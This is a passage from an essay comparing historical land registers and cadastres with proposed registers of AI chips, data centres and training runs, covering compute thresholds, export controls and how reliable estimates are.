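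By contrast, nobody in Ireland lost land by failing to update the Books of Survey and Distribution. Officials who wanted current information had to compile new sets, and the surviving sets differ on acreages and other details. The Royal Irish Academy cites the historian Geraldine Tallon, who compared the sets for one county and concluded that each reflected what a particular office needed at the time and that none was simply more correct than another.

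When the register is the source of title, a false entry can take land from its rightful owner. In *Frazer v Walker* (1967), a New Zealand woman forged her husband's signature on a mortgage of the house they owned together. The lenders registered the mortgage, and when the loan went unpaid they sold the house to a buyer who didn't know about the forgery. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, ruled that the buyer owned it. Torrens had foreseen such losses, and the original South Australian scheme included a fund to compensate people who lost land through the workings of the register. A buyer who commits fraud is not protected, but the system generally gives more weight to the entry a buyer can read than to how it got there.

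### Records that travel

In *Visualization and Cognition* (1986), the sociologist Bruno Latour tries to explain why records like these give distant offices so much power. He describes the French explorer La Pérouse landing on Sakhalin, in the north Pacific, in 1787. A local man drew an accurate map of the coast in the sand. Another saw that the tide was about to wash it away and copied it into one of the explorer's notebooks. The local people knew the coast well enough to redraw the map whenever they liked, but La Pérouse was passing through only once and had to bring something back to Versailles.

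Latour calls such records *immutable mobiles*, meaning people can carry them a long way without their content changing. He adds that they become much more powerful when someone can combine them. An official with hundreds of maps on one table can compare places that no traveller could see at once.

Petty's teams all used the same kinds of chain, scale and form, so the edges of their parish maps met. Clerks could join them into maps of baronies (subdivisions of a county), then into county maps, and finally into the first realistic map of the whole island. In 1707 the French captured a ship carrying a set of the barony maps, and the set is still in Paris. Fires in Dublin destroyed many of the originals in 1711 and the rest in 1922, but researchers have since used surviving copies to match the survey's townlands to their modern equivalents.

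To combine records from many places, an office needs them to be replicable, meaning that different surveyors would have written the same thing about the same field. It also needs copies that preserve what the surveyors wrote. Accurate copying alone isn't enough, because a clerk can copy one surveyor's guess perfectly a hundred times. Latour's account explains why such records are useful at a distance, but not whether they are true, and a wrong acreage can be copied and sent as easily as a right one.

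### Five tests for an enforceable record

The following five tests are our own synthesis of these cases. They assess whether officials can act on a record, not whether they should. The Down Survey, which helped take the land of thousands of families, does well on most of them.

1. The record picks out one thing. A reader must be able to tell which parcel an entry covers, and that it covers no other. The American description does this by itself, while an Irish townland name needed a map beside it. Land is an easy case because it stays where it is. A developer can copy an AI model, or retrain it and keep the old name.

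2. It is replicable. Two clerks counting squares on the same map would get the same acreage, but two soldiers could disagree about whether a bog was profitable. Officials can build a good deal of this in through standard forms, simple tasks and separate examiners. The entries most likely to fail are those that call for judgement, especially where the person judging gains from one of the answers.

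3. It names who answers for the thing. A tax collector can't send a bill to the northwest quarter of the southeast quarter of section 14. The Books of Survey and Distribution were useful for collecting quit rent because they put a person beside each parcel.

4. It stays current. This depends less on how well officials compile the record than on who loses when it goes out of date. Under a Torrens system the buyer does, and so has a reason to report the sale. The Irish government bore that cost itself, and had to pay for new compilations.

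5. It has legal effect. The Act of 1657 made Petty's allotments binding, Congress did the same for misplaced corners in 1805, and in South Australia an entry in the register is what makes someone the owner. If nothing depends on an entry, the record is only an inventory, however carefully someone compiled it.

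## Whether land records made states stronger

The English government that commissioned the Down Survey had an army in Ireland to enforce the results. Most governments that made cadastres wanted them for land taxes, which depend on thousands of owners paying every year. Political scientists and economists have tested whether states with better records went on to have more *state capacity*, the ability to carry out their decisions, as measured by higher revenue and better services. Comparisons between countries mostly suggest that records helped, but the most detailed study of a single survey, the one conducted in Napoleonic France, found little sign that it did.

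### Comparisons between countries

The largest dataset is in *Cadasters and Economic Growth* (D'Arcy, Nistotskaya and Olsson, 2023), which scores 159 countries for each year from 1000 to 2015 by multiplying three numbers. The first is 1 if the state ran a cadastre and 0 if it didn't. The second is 1 for a mapped cadastre and 0.75 for a written one. The third is the share of the country the cadastre covered. A written cadastre covering 40 per cent of a country therefore scores 1 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

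They then compared each country with itself over time, removing changes that affected every country in the same year and allowing for the country's own income in the previous four years. In their March 2023 draft, which covers 1950 to 2015, a move from no cadastre to a complete mapped one was associated with an immediate rise of 2.01 per cent in income per head. A later summary quoted by the Cato Institute (2024), apparently written by the same researchers, gives 2.86 per cent. Countries rarely make the whole move at once. The average substantial change in the score is about 0.3, which would mean a gain of about 0.9 per cent using the later figure.

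The draft's long-run estimate is much larger, a 51 per cent rise in income, compared with about 20 per cent for a transition to democracy. It comes from assuming that a reform raises income a little every year and that most of each gain carries over into the next, so small errors in the yearly figure grow too. The draft's standard error implies a 95 per cent range from slightly below zero to more than a doubling of income, so the 51 per cent is best read as a rough guess. Since 1900 the association has been strong in Europe and Africa but close to zero in Asia and Latin America.

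It is hard to tell whether the cadastres caused the growth. In Sweden, France, the Netherlands and Italy, growth was falling before the reform, so some of the later rise may be recovery from a crisis. France began its survey in the period when it also adopted a new legal code and reorganised its schools, army and taxes. In a separate test on 19 moves to a complete cadastre, income was 8.4 per cent higher than in similar countries in the year of the reform. A land record could hardly raise income that much within a year, which suggests that something else contributed. D’Arcy and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive but not necessarily causal".

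Sever (2026), in *Cadasters, Asset Tangibility, and Growth*, used the same scores to look for stronger evidence that cadastres cause growth. If cadastres help by making property secure, they should help most in industries that own a lot of buildings and machinery. Comparing industries within one country also removes the effect of anything that affects the whole country in a given year, such as a recovery or a new government. When a country moved from the bottom quarter of cadastre scores to the top quarter, its rubber industry, which relies heavily on physical assets, grew 4.3 percentage points more over ten years than its furniture industry, which doesn't. This is better evidence of cause, but it shows only the gap between industries, not the country's overall gain. The effect was larger in countries with English-style common law, possibly because their courts protect property and enforce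 contracts better.

Governments made many cadastres to tax land, but D'Arcy and colleagues found no effect on property taxes or on *direct* taxes generally, which people and firms pay straight to the state on what they own or earn. However, they found a strong effect on *indirect* taxes, such as those on sales and imports. They suggest this was because secure owners felt richer and spent more, and because more businesses began to operate formally.

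Their evidence on property markets is easier to interpret. A typical reform was associated with a wait to register property that was about 29 days shorter, compared with an average wait of 64 days. In Rwanda, the wait fell from 370 days in 2007 to 32 in 2013, after a national programme had registered the country's land. In Taiwan, after the Japanese colonial government made its cadastre, the number of parcels registered as sold rose from 4,500 in 1905 to more than 51,000 in 1906. Some of these sales would probably have happened anyway, unregistered, but a buyer or lender could now check them. Land records may also reduce conflict. In *Cadastral Reform and Social Conflict*, Valsecchi, Olsson and Kopylova (2026) studied 22 major reforms and found that conflict and political instability tended to fall one or two decades later.

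vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer (2023), in *No taxation without informational foundation*, found a stronger link with tax. They measured legibility mainly by how accurately a country's census records people's ages. Where people have no birth certificates, or census-takers do a poor job, too many people appear in the results as exactly 40 or 45. Between 1980 and the 2010s, countries one standard deviation higher on this measure collected 3.1 per cent of national income more in tax, including 1 per cent more in direct taxes. They found no link with personal income tax.

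The two studies disagree about direct taxes partly because they make different comparisons. vom Hau and colleagues compared countries with one another, allowing for income, democracy, population density and terrain. A country with an accurate census probably also has honest officials, working courts and good schools, and any of these could raise its tax revenue. D'Arcy and colleagues compared each country with itself as its cadastre changed, and the link with direct taxes disappeared. An age-accuracy score may also reflect a government's general competence rather than its use of any particular record.

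### What a cadastre score measures

Sweden illustrates the same problem. *State First, Then Democracy* (D'Arcy and Nistotskaya, 2015) gives Sweden and Finland the joint highest score among 78 democracies. The score counts the years a country had a cadastre before it became democratic, giving better cadastres more weight. Sweden gets half a point for each of the 98 years from 1530 to 1628, when it had written land records, and a full point for each of the 286 years from then until 1914, for a total of 335.

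The idea behind the score is that everybody wants public services but would rather someone else paid for them. A government can make people contribute only if it can see who isn't. Voters are unlikely to ask for this monitoring, so a state that becomes democratic before it has built such a system may never build one. As predicted, countries with higher scores now have more effective governments and less corruption. A score one standard deviation higher also went with about 11 more points on the international PISA school tests, after allowing for how democratic the country was, how long it had been democratic, and how complex its economy was. This supports having records before elections, but it doesn't imply that a government should put off making rules until its records are ready.

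Between 1628 and the 1670s, Swedish surveyors drew about 12,000 large-scale maps of villages and farms. The score counts the mapping as complete from 1628. More importantly, the historians Roger Kain and Elizabeth Baigent found that the survey was "never directly used for a revision of tax". Sweden did become very good at collecting taxes, but it had other records. The king's bailiffs were compiling tax registers of individual peasant households by about 1540, and from 1686 the law required the clergy to keep records on all their parishioners. The maps may have helped in ways other than revising taxes, or they may simply be a sign that Sweden had a government that kept many kinds of records.

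Researchers also disagree about which countries had cadastres. D'Arcy and Nistotskaya score Chile only 9 and say it had no cadastre until the second half of the twentieth century. Vom Hau and colleagues describe a Chilean cadastre of rural property in the 1830s and another in 1874 that included towns. One team may have used a stricter definition of a cadastre. Either way, these scores are not fully replicable.

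### France's Napoleonic survey

The French case avoids much of this because a single country surveyed its land gradually and left dated maps. In 1791 revolutionary legislators created a land tax meant to take the same proportion of every owner's income from land. Nobody had a consistent record of what land was worth, so officials divided the tax between places by guesswork and bargaining. According to an official report of 1817, the average rate was 16.6 per cent in the department of Cantal and 10 per cent in neighbouring Haute-Loire. Within a single department, some people paid 2.4 per cent and others 50 per cent.

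In 1807 Napoleon ordered a survey of every plot in France. Each year officials chose one or two *cantons* (groups of neighbouring communes, the smallest units of local government) in each department. Surveyors mapped the communes' boundaries and then the individual properties, and government-appointed experts valued each property. They had covered about a third of the country when Napoleon fell in 1814. The rest took until about 1846.

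Degrave (2024), in *The Limits of Informational Capacity*, used the dates on the maps to work out when surveyors reached each of 2,697 cantons, 93 per cent of the total. She then used *difference-in-differences*, which here compares changes in land tax between departments surveyed to different extents. Suppose that over ten years surveyors covered half of one department and a tenth of another. If the land tax fell by 5 per cent in both, the cause was probably something like a war or a national tax cut, and the estimated effect of the survey is zero. If the tax rose by 5 per cent in the first department and stayed level in the second, the method attributes the difference to the survey. This assumes that without the survey, tax would have changed by the same amount in both places. Degrave couldn't test that directly, but tax had followed similar trends in heavily and lightly surveyed departments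 before the work began.

She could compare cantons for building projects and common land, but she had land tax figures only for whole departments, so she compared the tax with the share of each department's area that surveyors had covered. As the survey advanced, the land tax did not rise and may have fallen slightly. Tax collectors in surveyed areas were just as likely to be local men, which Degrave treats as a sign of a less professional service. Officials also spent as much as before on the soldiers they lodged with people who paid late. A gain in a few cantons could be hidden inside a department's total, but a large gain would probably have shown up.

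Revenue is a somewhat unfair test of this survey. Officials said at the time that it was meant to make the tax fair, not to raise more money. They set each department's tax from above, so a better map would mainly change who paid it. The best test would be whether neighbours with equally good land began to pay equal amounts, and Degrave's data don't show whether they did.

The survey did change how people used land. Five years after a central survey, cantons were 3.6 per cent more likely to have a public building project approved. Communes also became more likely to rent out or sell common land, although this result covers only 28 departments and rests on rather rough data. A mayor could use an official map to plan a road or mark off a field for rent, even if the tax office never used it. In France the map is still not legal proof of ownership.

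### Who controls the survey

Politicians changed the survey's purpose before surveyors had finished it. After Napoleon's fall, the restored monarchy cut funding for the survey. Royalists disliked the project because it seemed to confirm the Revolution's confiscations of land. Communes whose tax had gone up complained, and the government cancelled the increases.

An 1821 law made the survey optional, left departments to pay for it, and put local landowners in charge of valuing land instead of outside experts. Landowners now helped set their own tax bills, similar to how AI companies count their own training operations. The law also limited the survey to comparing properties within a commune, so valuations could no longer shift the tax burden between departments, such as from Cantal to Haute-Loire, which had been one of the main reasons for a national survey.

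By then the land tax also mattered less to the government. Indirect taxes grew from about 20 per cent of ordinary revenue to about 60 per cent by the 1820s. Landowners also had a political reason to leave the land tax alone. Until 1848 only men who paid a lot of tax could vote, so changing how much each man paid might change who could vote.

The switch of 1821 allowed Degrave to test whether it matters who runs a survey. She compared nearby communes on opposite sides of a canton boundary, where experts from the centre had surveyed one canton before 1821 and the other was surveyed under the new law. In 1881 the centrally surveyed communes collected about 3.5 per cent more direct tax per head. She found no difference in population or in the number of banks.

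This is the best evidence in these studies that control of a survey matters, but it isn't conclusive. The government tended to survey the more fertile cantons and those nearer administrative capitals first. Even close to the boundaries, the centrally surveyed communes had flatter land and less forest. Degrave adjusted for these differences but says that others she couldn't observe might explain the result. She suggests that owners were more willing to pay when an outsider had valued their land fairly. That is plausible, though by 1881 the central surveys were at least sixty years old. In the February 2026 version of the study, Degrave concludes that the cadastre failed as a broad tax reform but "arguably strengthened the state’s reach at the local level".

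Landowners elsewhere also shaped records to suit themselves without having to block them. In Colombia, where ownership was often disputed, registering land could strengthen a person's claim to it. *One-Eyed State* (Sánchez-Talanquer, 2020) therefore questions the common assumption that landholders oppose registration because it leads to taxes. Degrave cites this case, along with a study of Brazil by Darin Christensen and Francisco Garfias, to show that powerful landholders can use a cadastre to defend their property while keeping their taxes low. Local elites influenced Colombia's cadastre until a central one replaced it in 1935. Such a cadastre can record ownership quite reliably but land values much less so.

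Landowners were more helpful in Argentina and Chile, according to vom Hau and colleagues. By the late 1860s, large Chilean landowners believed that better statistics would make crop prices more predictable, and this began to outweigh their fear of higher taxes. Their national association pressed provincial officials to collect more detailed figures. In Buenos Aires, owners wanted clearer boundaries because they were starting to sell to the world market. In 1864, the province published its first cadastral map covering most legally owned land. Secure property helped exports grow, and the government gained mainly from taxes on trade rather than on land.

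So landowners' influence doesn't always make a record inaccurate. In the Argentine and Chilean examples, they wanted accurate figures because they planned to use them. In France after 1821, owners helped set the valuations that determined their own tax, which gave them a reason to set them low. A landowner could easily report last year's wheat harvest accurately and still undervalue his own fields.

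### Offices that use the records

A cadastre raises revenue only if someone compares what people owe with what they have paid and collects the difference. In *The Rise of Fiscal Capacity*, Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand (2024) studied this task in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of hundreds of mostly German territories. In the early sixteenth century, a typical prince's income came from farms, tolls, mines and forests. Local offices collected it and spent most of it locally, with little bookkeeping. Princes who were short of money pawned whole towns to local nobles, and often had no careful record of who owned what.

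Between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, some princes set up a *Chamber*, a permanent central office that gathered all the local offices' accounts and inspected them on a fixed schedule. It needed few people. Württemberg's had a master, six councillors, a secretary, a bookkeeper and four scribes. Cantoni and colleagues dated the change in 39 territories and followed the rulers of more than 2,000 towns from 1400 to 1789. Territories with a Chamber were less likely to disappear and tended to grow and become more compact. They also pawned fewer towns and spent more on fortifications.

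Better-run territories might have been more likely both to survive and to set up a Chamber. The study therefore used the Empire's war taxes, which came at irregular times and in varying amounts, mostly to pay for fighting the Ottomans on its eastern border. None of the territories in this part of the study was near the fighting. A prince could pass the tax on to his subjects and, if his officials were efficient enough, keep some of the money. Princes were more likely to set up a Chamber soon after one of these taxes was demanded. This makes it more believable that the Chambers themselves helped territories survive, but they combined better records with new powers of inspection, and the study can't separate their effects.

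Chile's experience shows that a record's value to a state depends heavily on what the government wants to do with it. Its 1874 cadastre included urban property for the first time, and in 1878 the government introduced a tax on that property. By 1883, this tax and new taxes on income and inheritance were together the third-largest source of revenue. Chile then began exporting much more nitrate, which was used in fertiliser and explosives, and the government abolished all three taxes. It still had the information it needed to collect them, but nitrate was an easier source of money.

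### What this says about "before"

French officials collected the land tax for decades in places that nobody had surveyed, and it did not bring in much less before the surveyors arrived than afterwards. This counts against the view that governments cannot enforce tax rules without a shared record. But the law of 1791 also said that everyone should pay the same proportion, and officials were plainly failing to achieve that when one owner paid 2.4 per cent and another paid 50. Poor records may be enough to raise money but not to treat taxpayers equally. France never properly tested whether a cadastre would have fixed this inequality, because it gave up on equal treatment between communes in the 1821 law, while the survey was still under way.

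vom Hau and colleagues come closest to defending the sequence reading, since they argue that states first learn to collect information and then learn to tax. Chile's urban property tax fits this well. Their Argentine evidence fits less neatly. Argentina introduced taxes on alcohol and several other goods in 1890 and 1891, and figures on alcohol production were available only from 1891. In 1895 it set up an office to check the figures. Two years later, finance officials studied how higher rates had affected production, using only the figures from 1895 onwards because they trusted those. The tax came first, then the data, then better data, and then a better-informed discussion of the tax. In Germany, too, a demand for taxes often came before the office that kept the accounts, and France had its land tax sixteen years before Napoleon ordered the survey.

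Overall, the evidence fits co-growth best, but its prediction that records improve when officials use them for enforcement and deteriorate otherwise is only partly right. The alcohol statistics fit that prediction. The Swedish and French surveys fit it less well, because both governments finished mapping their countries even though one never used its maps to revise taxes and the other had largely given up on its original plan. Other people used land records for purposes such as marking boundaries, planning roads and selling farms. Their interest can keep a record going after officials have lost interest in using it for enforcement, but, as in Colombia, it can also affect what goes into the record.

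## Registers of chips, data centres and training runs

Most of what goes into an AI model is harder to track than land. A developer can copy a dataset in minutes, and engineers who change jobs take training methods with them. Compute is the part of AI most like land, because a chip is a physical object with a location, and while one company is using all of it, nobody else can. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, describes leading systems that have more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city.

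Few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs most of those sold outside China, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces nearly all of the leading designs. The main Chinese designer, Huawei, is far behind in volume. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory AI chips need) in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. An official who wanted to know where new AI chips were going could therefore start with the sales records of a handful of firms, whereas Petty needed about a thousand people to find out who held what land in Ireland.

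Unlike fields, though, chips can move, and their owners replace them after a few years.

### What a register could list

A chip register would list each chip's serial number, type, owner and location, and owners would update it at every sale. Officials could then trace a missing shipment, or notice that one buyer had accumulated enough chips for a large training run through many small purchases. They would need to know the type because the number of chips alone can be a poor guide to computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The computing power of those shipments doubled because more of the chips were newer and more powerful.

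Even a perfect chip register wouldn't show what anyone was running on the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top labs. That compute probably goes to smaller language-model companies, to firms running models that anyone can download, and to systems that generate video, study proteins or recommend products.

A data-centre register would list each building's address, operator, power supply and total computing speed, and perhaps its largest customers. Officials could use it to see where a frontier training run could take place and whom to contact. Data centres are easier to find than chips or training runs, because a building that uses as much power as a city needs planning permits and a grid connection, and is visible in satellite photographs. But a list of buildings would not show what each one is being used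 for, since the same building might train one very large model this month and answer questions from millions of users the next.

A register of training runs would record who ran each one, when, on which machines and with how many operations. It is the only one of these records that could directly show whether a law like New York's applies. It is also the hardest to check, because once a run ends, the chips are reused and only the weights and the developer's own logs remain.

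### Two ways to measure a training run

An assessor can estimate a run's size from the model. Language models process text in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the computer uses each *parameter* (the usual technical word for a weight) in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more. So:

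training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 that California and New York use.

An assessor has to put the right parameter count into the formula, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, well below the European threshold. An assessor who mistakenly used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25, well above it.

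Developers increasingly keep both numbers secret. An assessor can then work from the hardware instead:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and in a large system some are always breaking down.

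Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 30 days. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so at full speed the chips would perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations. Two assessors who agree on these facts can still reach opposite legal results. One assumes 30 per cent utilisation and gets 7.8 × 10^25 operations, below the New York threshold. The other assumes 45 per cent and gets 1.2 × 10^26, above it.

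The run crosses the threshold at a utilisation of 38.6 per cent. Meta reported utilisation of between 38 and 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3.1 model, depending on the stage of training, so the run could realistically fall above or below the threshold. Only the developer can measure its actual utilisation.

Assessors can also disagree about a chip's peak speed, because the same chip may run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Developers often save memory by having chips redo some calculations instead of storing the answers, and a law has to specify whether those repeated operations count. It also has to specify whether to include abandoned runs and the work of generating artificial training text. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either formula if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. If the run in this example had actually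 used 10^26 operations, both assessors' estimates would be within that margin.

This uncertainty matters less than it may seem, because training runs differ in size by factors of thousands and most are far from any threshold. Epoch AI found that the compute used for the most notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer's largest runs grow from half a threshold to twice it in about a year, so the uncertainty affects perhaps one generation of each developer's models.

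For that generation, the developer has a reason to choose assumptions that keep it below the threshold. A legislature could deal with this by setting a default, such as telling assessors to assume 50 per cent utilisation unless the developer produces logs that show less. The result would sometimes be wrong, but two offices would get the same answer, and the company that holds the logs would have a reason to hand them over. Congress did something similar in 1805, when it made survey corners legally binding even where surveyors had misplaced them.

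### The American reporting duty of 2023

The United States briefly required reports on both training runs and large data centres. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told companies to inform the federal government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone who had a computing cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report its existence, location and computing power. The example cluster above, with 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each, would have just reached that threshold.

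The two thresholds worked together quite well. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster just large enough to report would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Officials would therefore have known about most of the places that could quickly complete a reportable run, and could have asked questions if a company reported a cluster but no training run.

The duty lasted less than fifteen months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Like the French cadastre after Napoleon's fall, the record lost political support before officials had completed it. Biden had relied on an existing defence production law rather than a new act of Congress, so his successor could end the duty without Congress. The duty ended too soon to show whether the reports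 would have helped anybody enforce a rule.

### What export rules record

The most detailed official records of AI chips now come from export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips companies may send abroad and to whom. Since 2022, it has tried to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get. Each licence application records the seller, buyer, product and destination, but the Bureau doesn't keep a register of chips.

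Some of the Bureau's rules come close to creating a register. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centres apply to join an approved list. Each entry gives the data centre's name and address and the items it may receive, according to Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024). The list isn't a register in the strict sense, because a data centre can lawfully stay off it. But joining brings a benefit, since sellers don't need a licence for shipments that match the entry. Buyers of land under a Torrens system similarly benefit from reporting their purchases.

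The Bureau also uses the few factories that make advanced chips as checkpoints. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out how chip factories and packaging companies should check the firms that order from them. If the designer of an advanced chip isn't on an approved or authorised list, the factory must presume that the chip is a controlled one meant for data centres, unless it can show otherwise. Like a default figure for utilisation, this presumption gives a company that could find out the facts a reason to do so.

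In January 2026 the Bureau set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China itself, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can be no more than half of what the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. To apply the cap, officials need a reliable count of domestic sales as well as exports, but no American law otherwise requires a seller to tell the government where the chips it sells domestically go.

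### Rented chips

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them in third countries, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network did not count as an export. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

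The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows the gap. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved.

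Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance*. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model in any useful time.

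The new rule on AI chip sales abroad gives data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the restricted companies 90 days to comply, until mid-February 2027. A separate 30-day clause covers some shipments that were already on their way. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead writes that the 90 days are for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales to get a licence.

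The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will pass them on to others. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if whoever exports or transfers the chips meets reporting requirements. As with the list of approved data centres, the Bureau gets information by offering companies lighter licensing requirements in exchange.

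Enforcing the rule will depend on data centres knowing who their customers are. The Bureau expects them to investigate direct and indirect ownership, which is difficult when a customer is a subsidiary of a subsidiary or rents through a reseller. Ownership has already caused confusion under an earlier rule, which since November 2023 has required sellers to have a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in the restricted countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Bureau had to confirm in May 2026 that this requirement still covered those companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

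Officials may also disagree about what counts as one data centre. The threshold applies to a single site or to "linked" sites, which share work and data over a network as a unified whole, and many cloud companies connect their sites to some extent. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. Whether a customer needs a licence to rent chips could therefore depend on what it runs on them, which neither a chip register nor a data-centre register would show.

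The House of Representatives has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Bureau regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November rule addresses remote access mostly by controlling who may send chips to a data centre and what may happen to them afterwards.

So far, these controls fit the view that rules and records develop together better than the view that records must come first. The Bureau wrote its rules before it had any list of where the chips were, found that companies could get round them, and then demanded more information. But it learned about at least some of the gaps from journalists and researchers rather than from its own files.

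### Chips that move

An export record gives a chip's first destination. If the buyer resells the chip or ships it elsewhere, the record stays the same unless somebody reports the change. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed. Some of those chips may have ended up in China. The continuing uncertainty, even after sales this large, shows how little information export records contain about where chips go after their first destination.

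The government of the country where chips first arrive can help track them. Malaysia told the World Trade Organization in July 2026 that it requires a licence to export advanced AI chips (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026). The same law also covers goods in transit and the brokers who arrange the deals. A chip that goes from the United States to Malaysia and on to a third country should now appear in two governments' files.

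The Chip Security Act, as introduced by US Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export, and would require exporters to report any diversion they learn of. One way to verify a chip's location is for a server at a known place to send it a coded message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server.

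A server in Kuala Lumpur could use a location check to confirm that a chip was not in Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres away, but not to establish which building it was in. Location checks could keep a chip register current after a sale, when export records are weakest, but they wouldn't show who was using a chip, including anyone renting it.

### Counting from outside

Researchers can collect some information about AI computing without any legal powers. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Epoch AI used public information to compile a dataset of more than 500 systems for 2019 to 2025. It estimated that this covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power. For more recent work on the largest data centres, it has also used satellite images, building permits and company statements. For example, its researchers can count the cooling units on a roof, estimate how much heat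 they can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the chips inside use.

Each step adds some error. A site that draws 150 megawatts holds 100,000 chips if each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. If the true figure is between 1.2 and 1.8 kilowatts, the site holds between 83,000 and 125,000. Because utilisation is also uncertain, a month of training on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second could use between 6.5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI gives similar ranges with its estimates of the compute used to train particular models. Even the estimates it labels "confident" could be about three times too high or too low.

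That is accurate enough for many purposes. In November 2026 the group estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the estimates for the two sites were each off by a factor of 1.5, in opposite directions, the true figure could be as low as 3 per cent or as high as 16. Horinger would still be much smaller, so a government could reasonably use the comparison to judge whether export controls are working. The same margin of error would be too large for a prosecutor trying to prove that a training run had passed 10^26 operations.

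Epoch AI's work also counts against the strong claim that AI governance needs registers before it can govern, since Epoch, an outside group, found many of the largest sites without making anyone register them. But nobody has to answer Epoch's questions or correct its mistakes. It can identify a building and usually the operator, but it often has to guess who rents the machines inside.

### Whether compute still tracks capability

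A threshold in FLOP is useful only if models that take more compute to train are generally more capable and more dangerous. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that this relationship was too uncertain and changing too quickly to base policy on.

Training methods keep improving, so developers can produce an equally good model with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, which is below New York's threshold and only just above the European one. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers and get much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

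More of the computation also happens after *pretraining*, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In later stages, the model may attempt millions of problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Once in use, it can spend much longer on a difficult question than on an easy one. Under a law that counts only training operations, a model that answers immediately and one that works on a task all day can have the same count.

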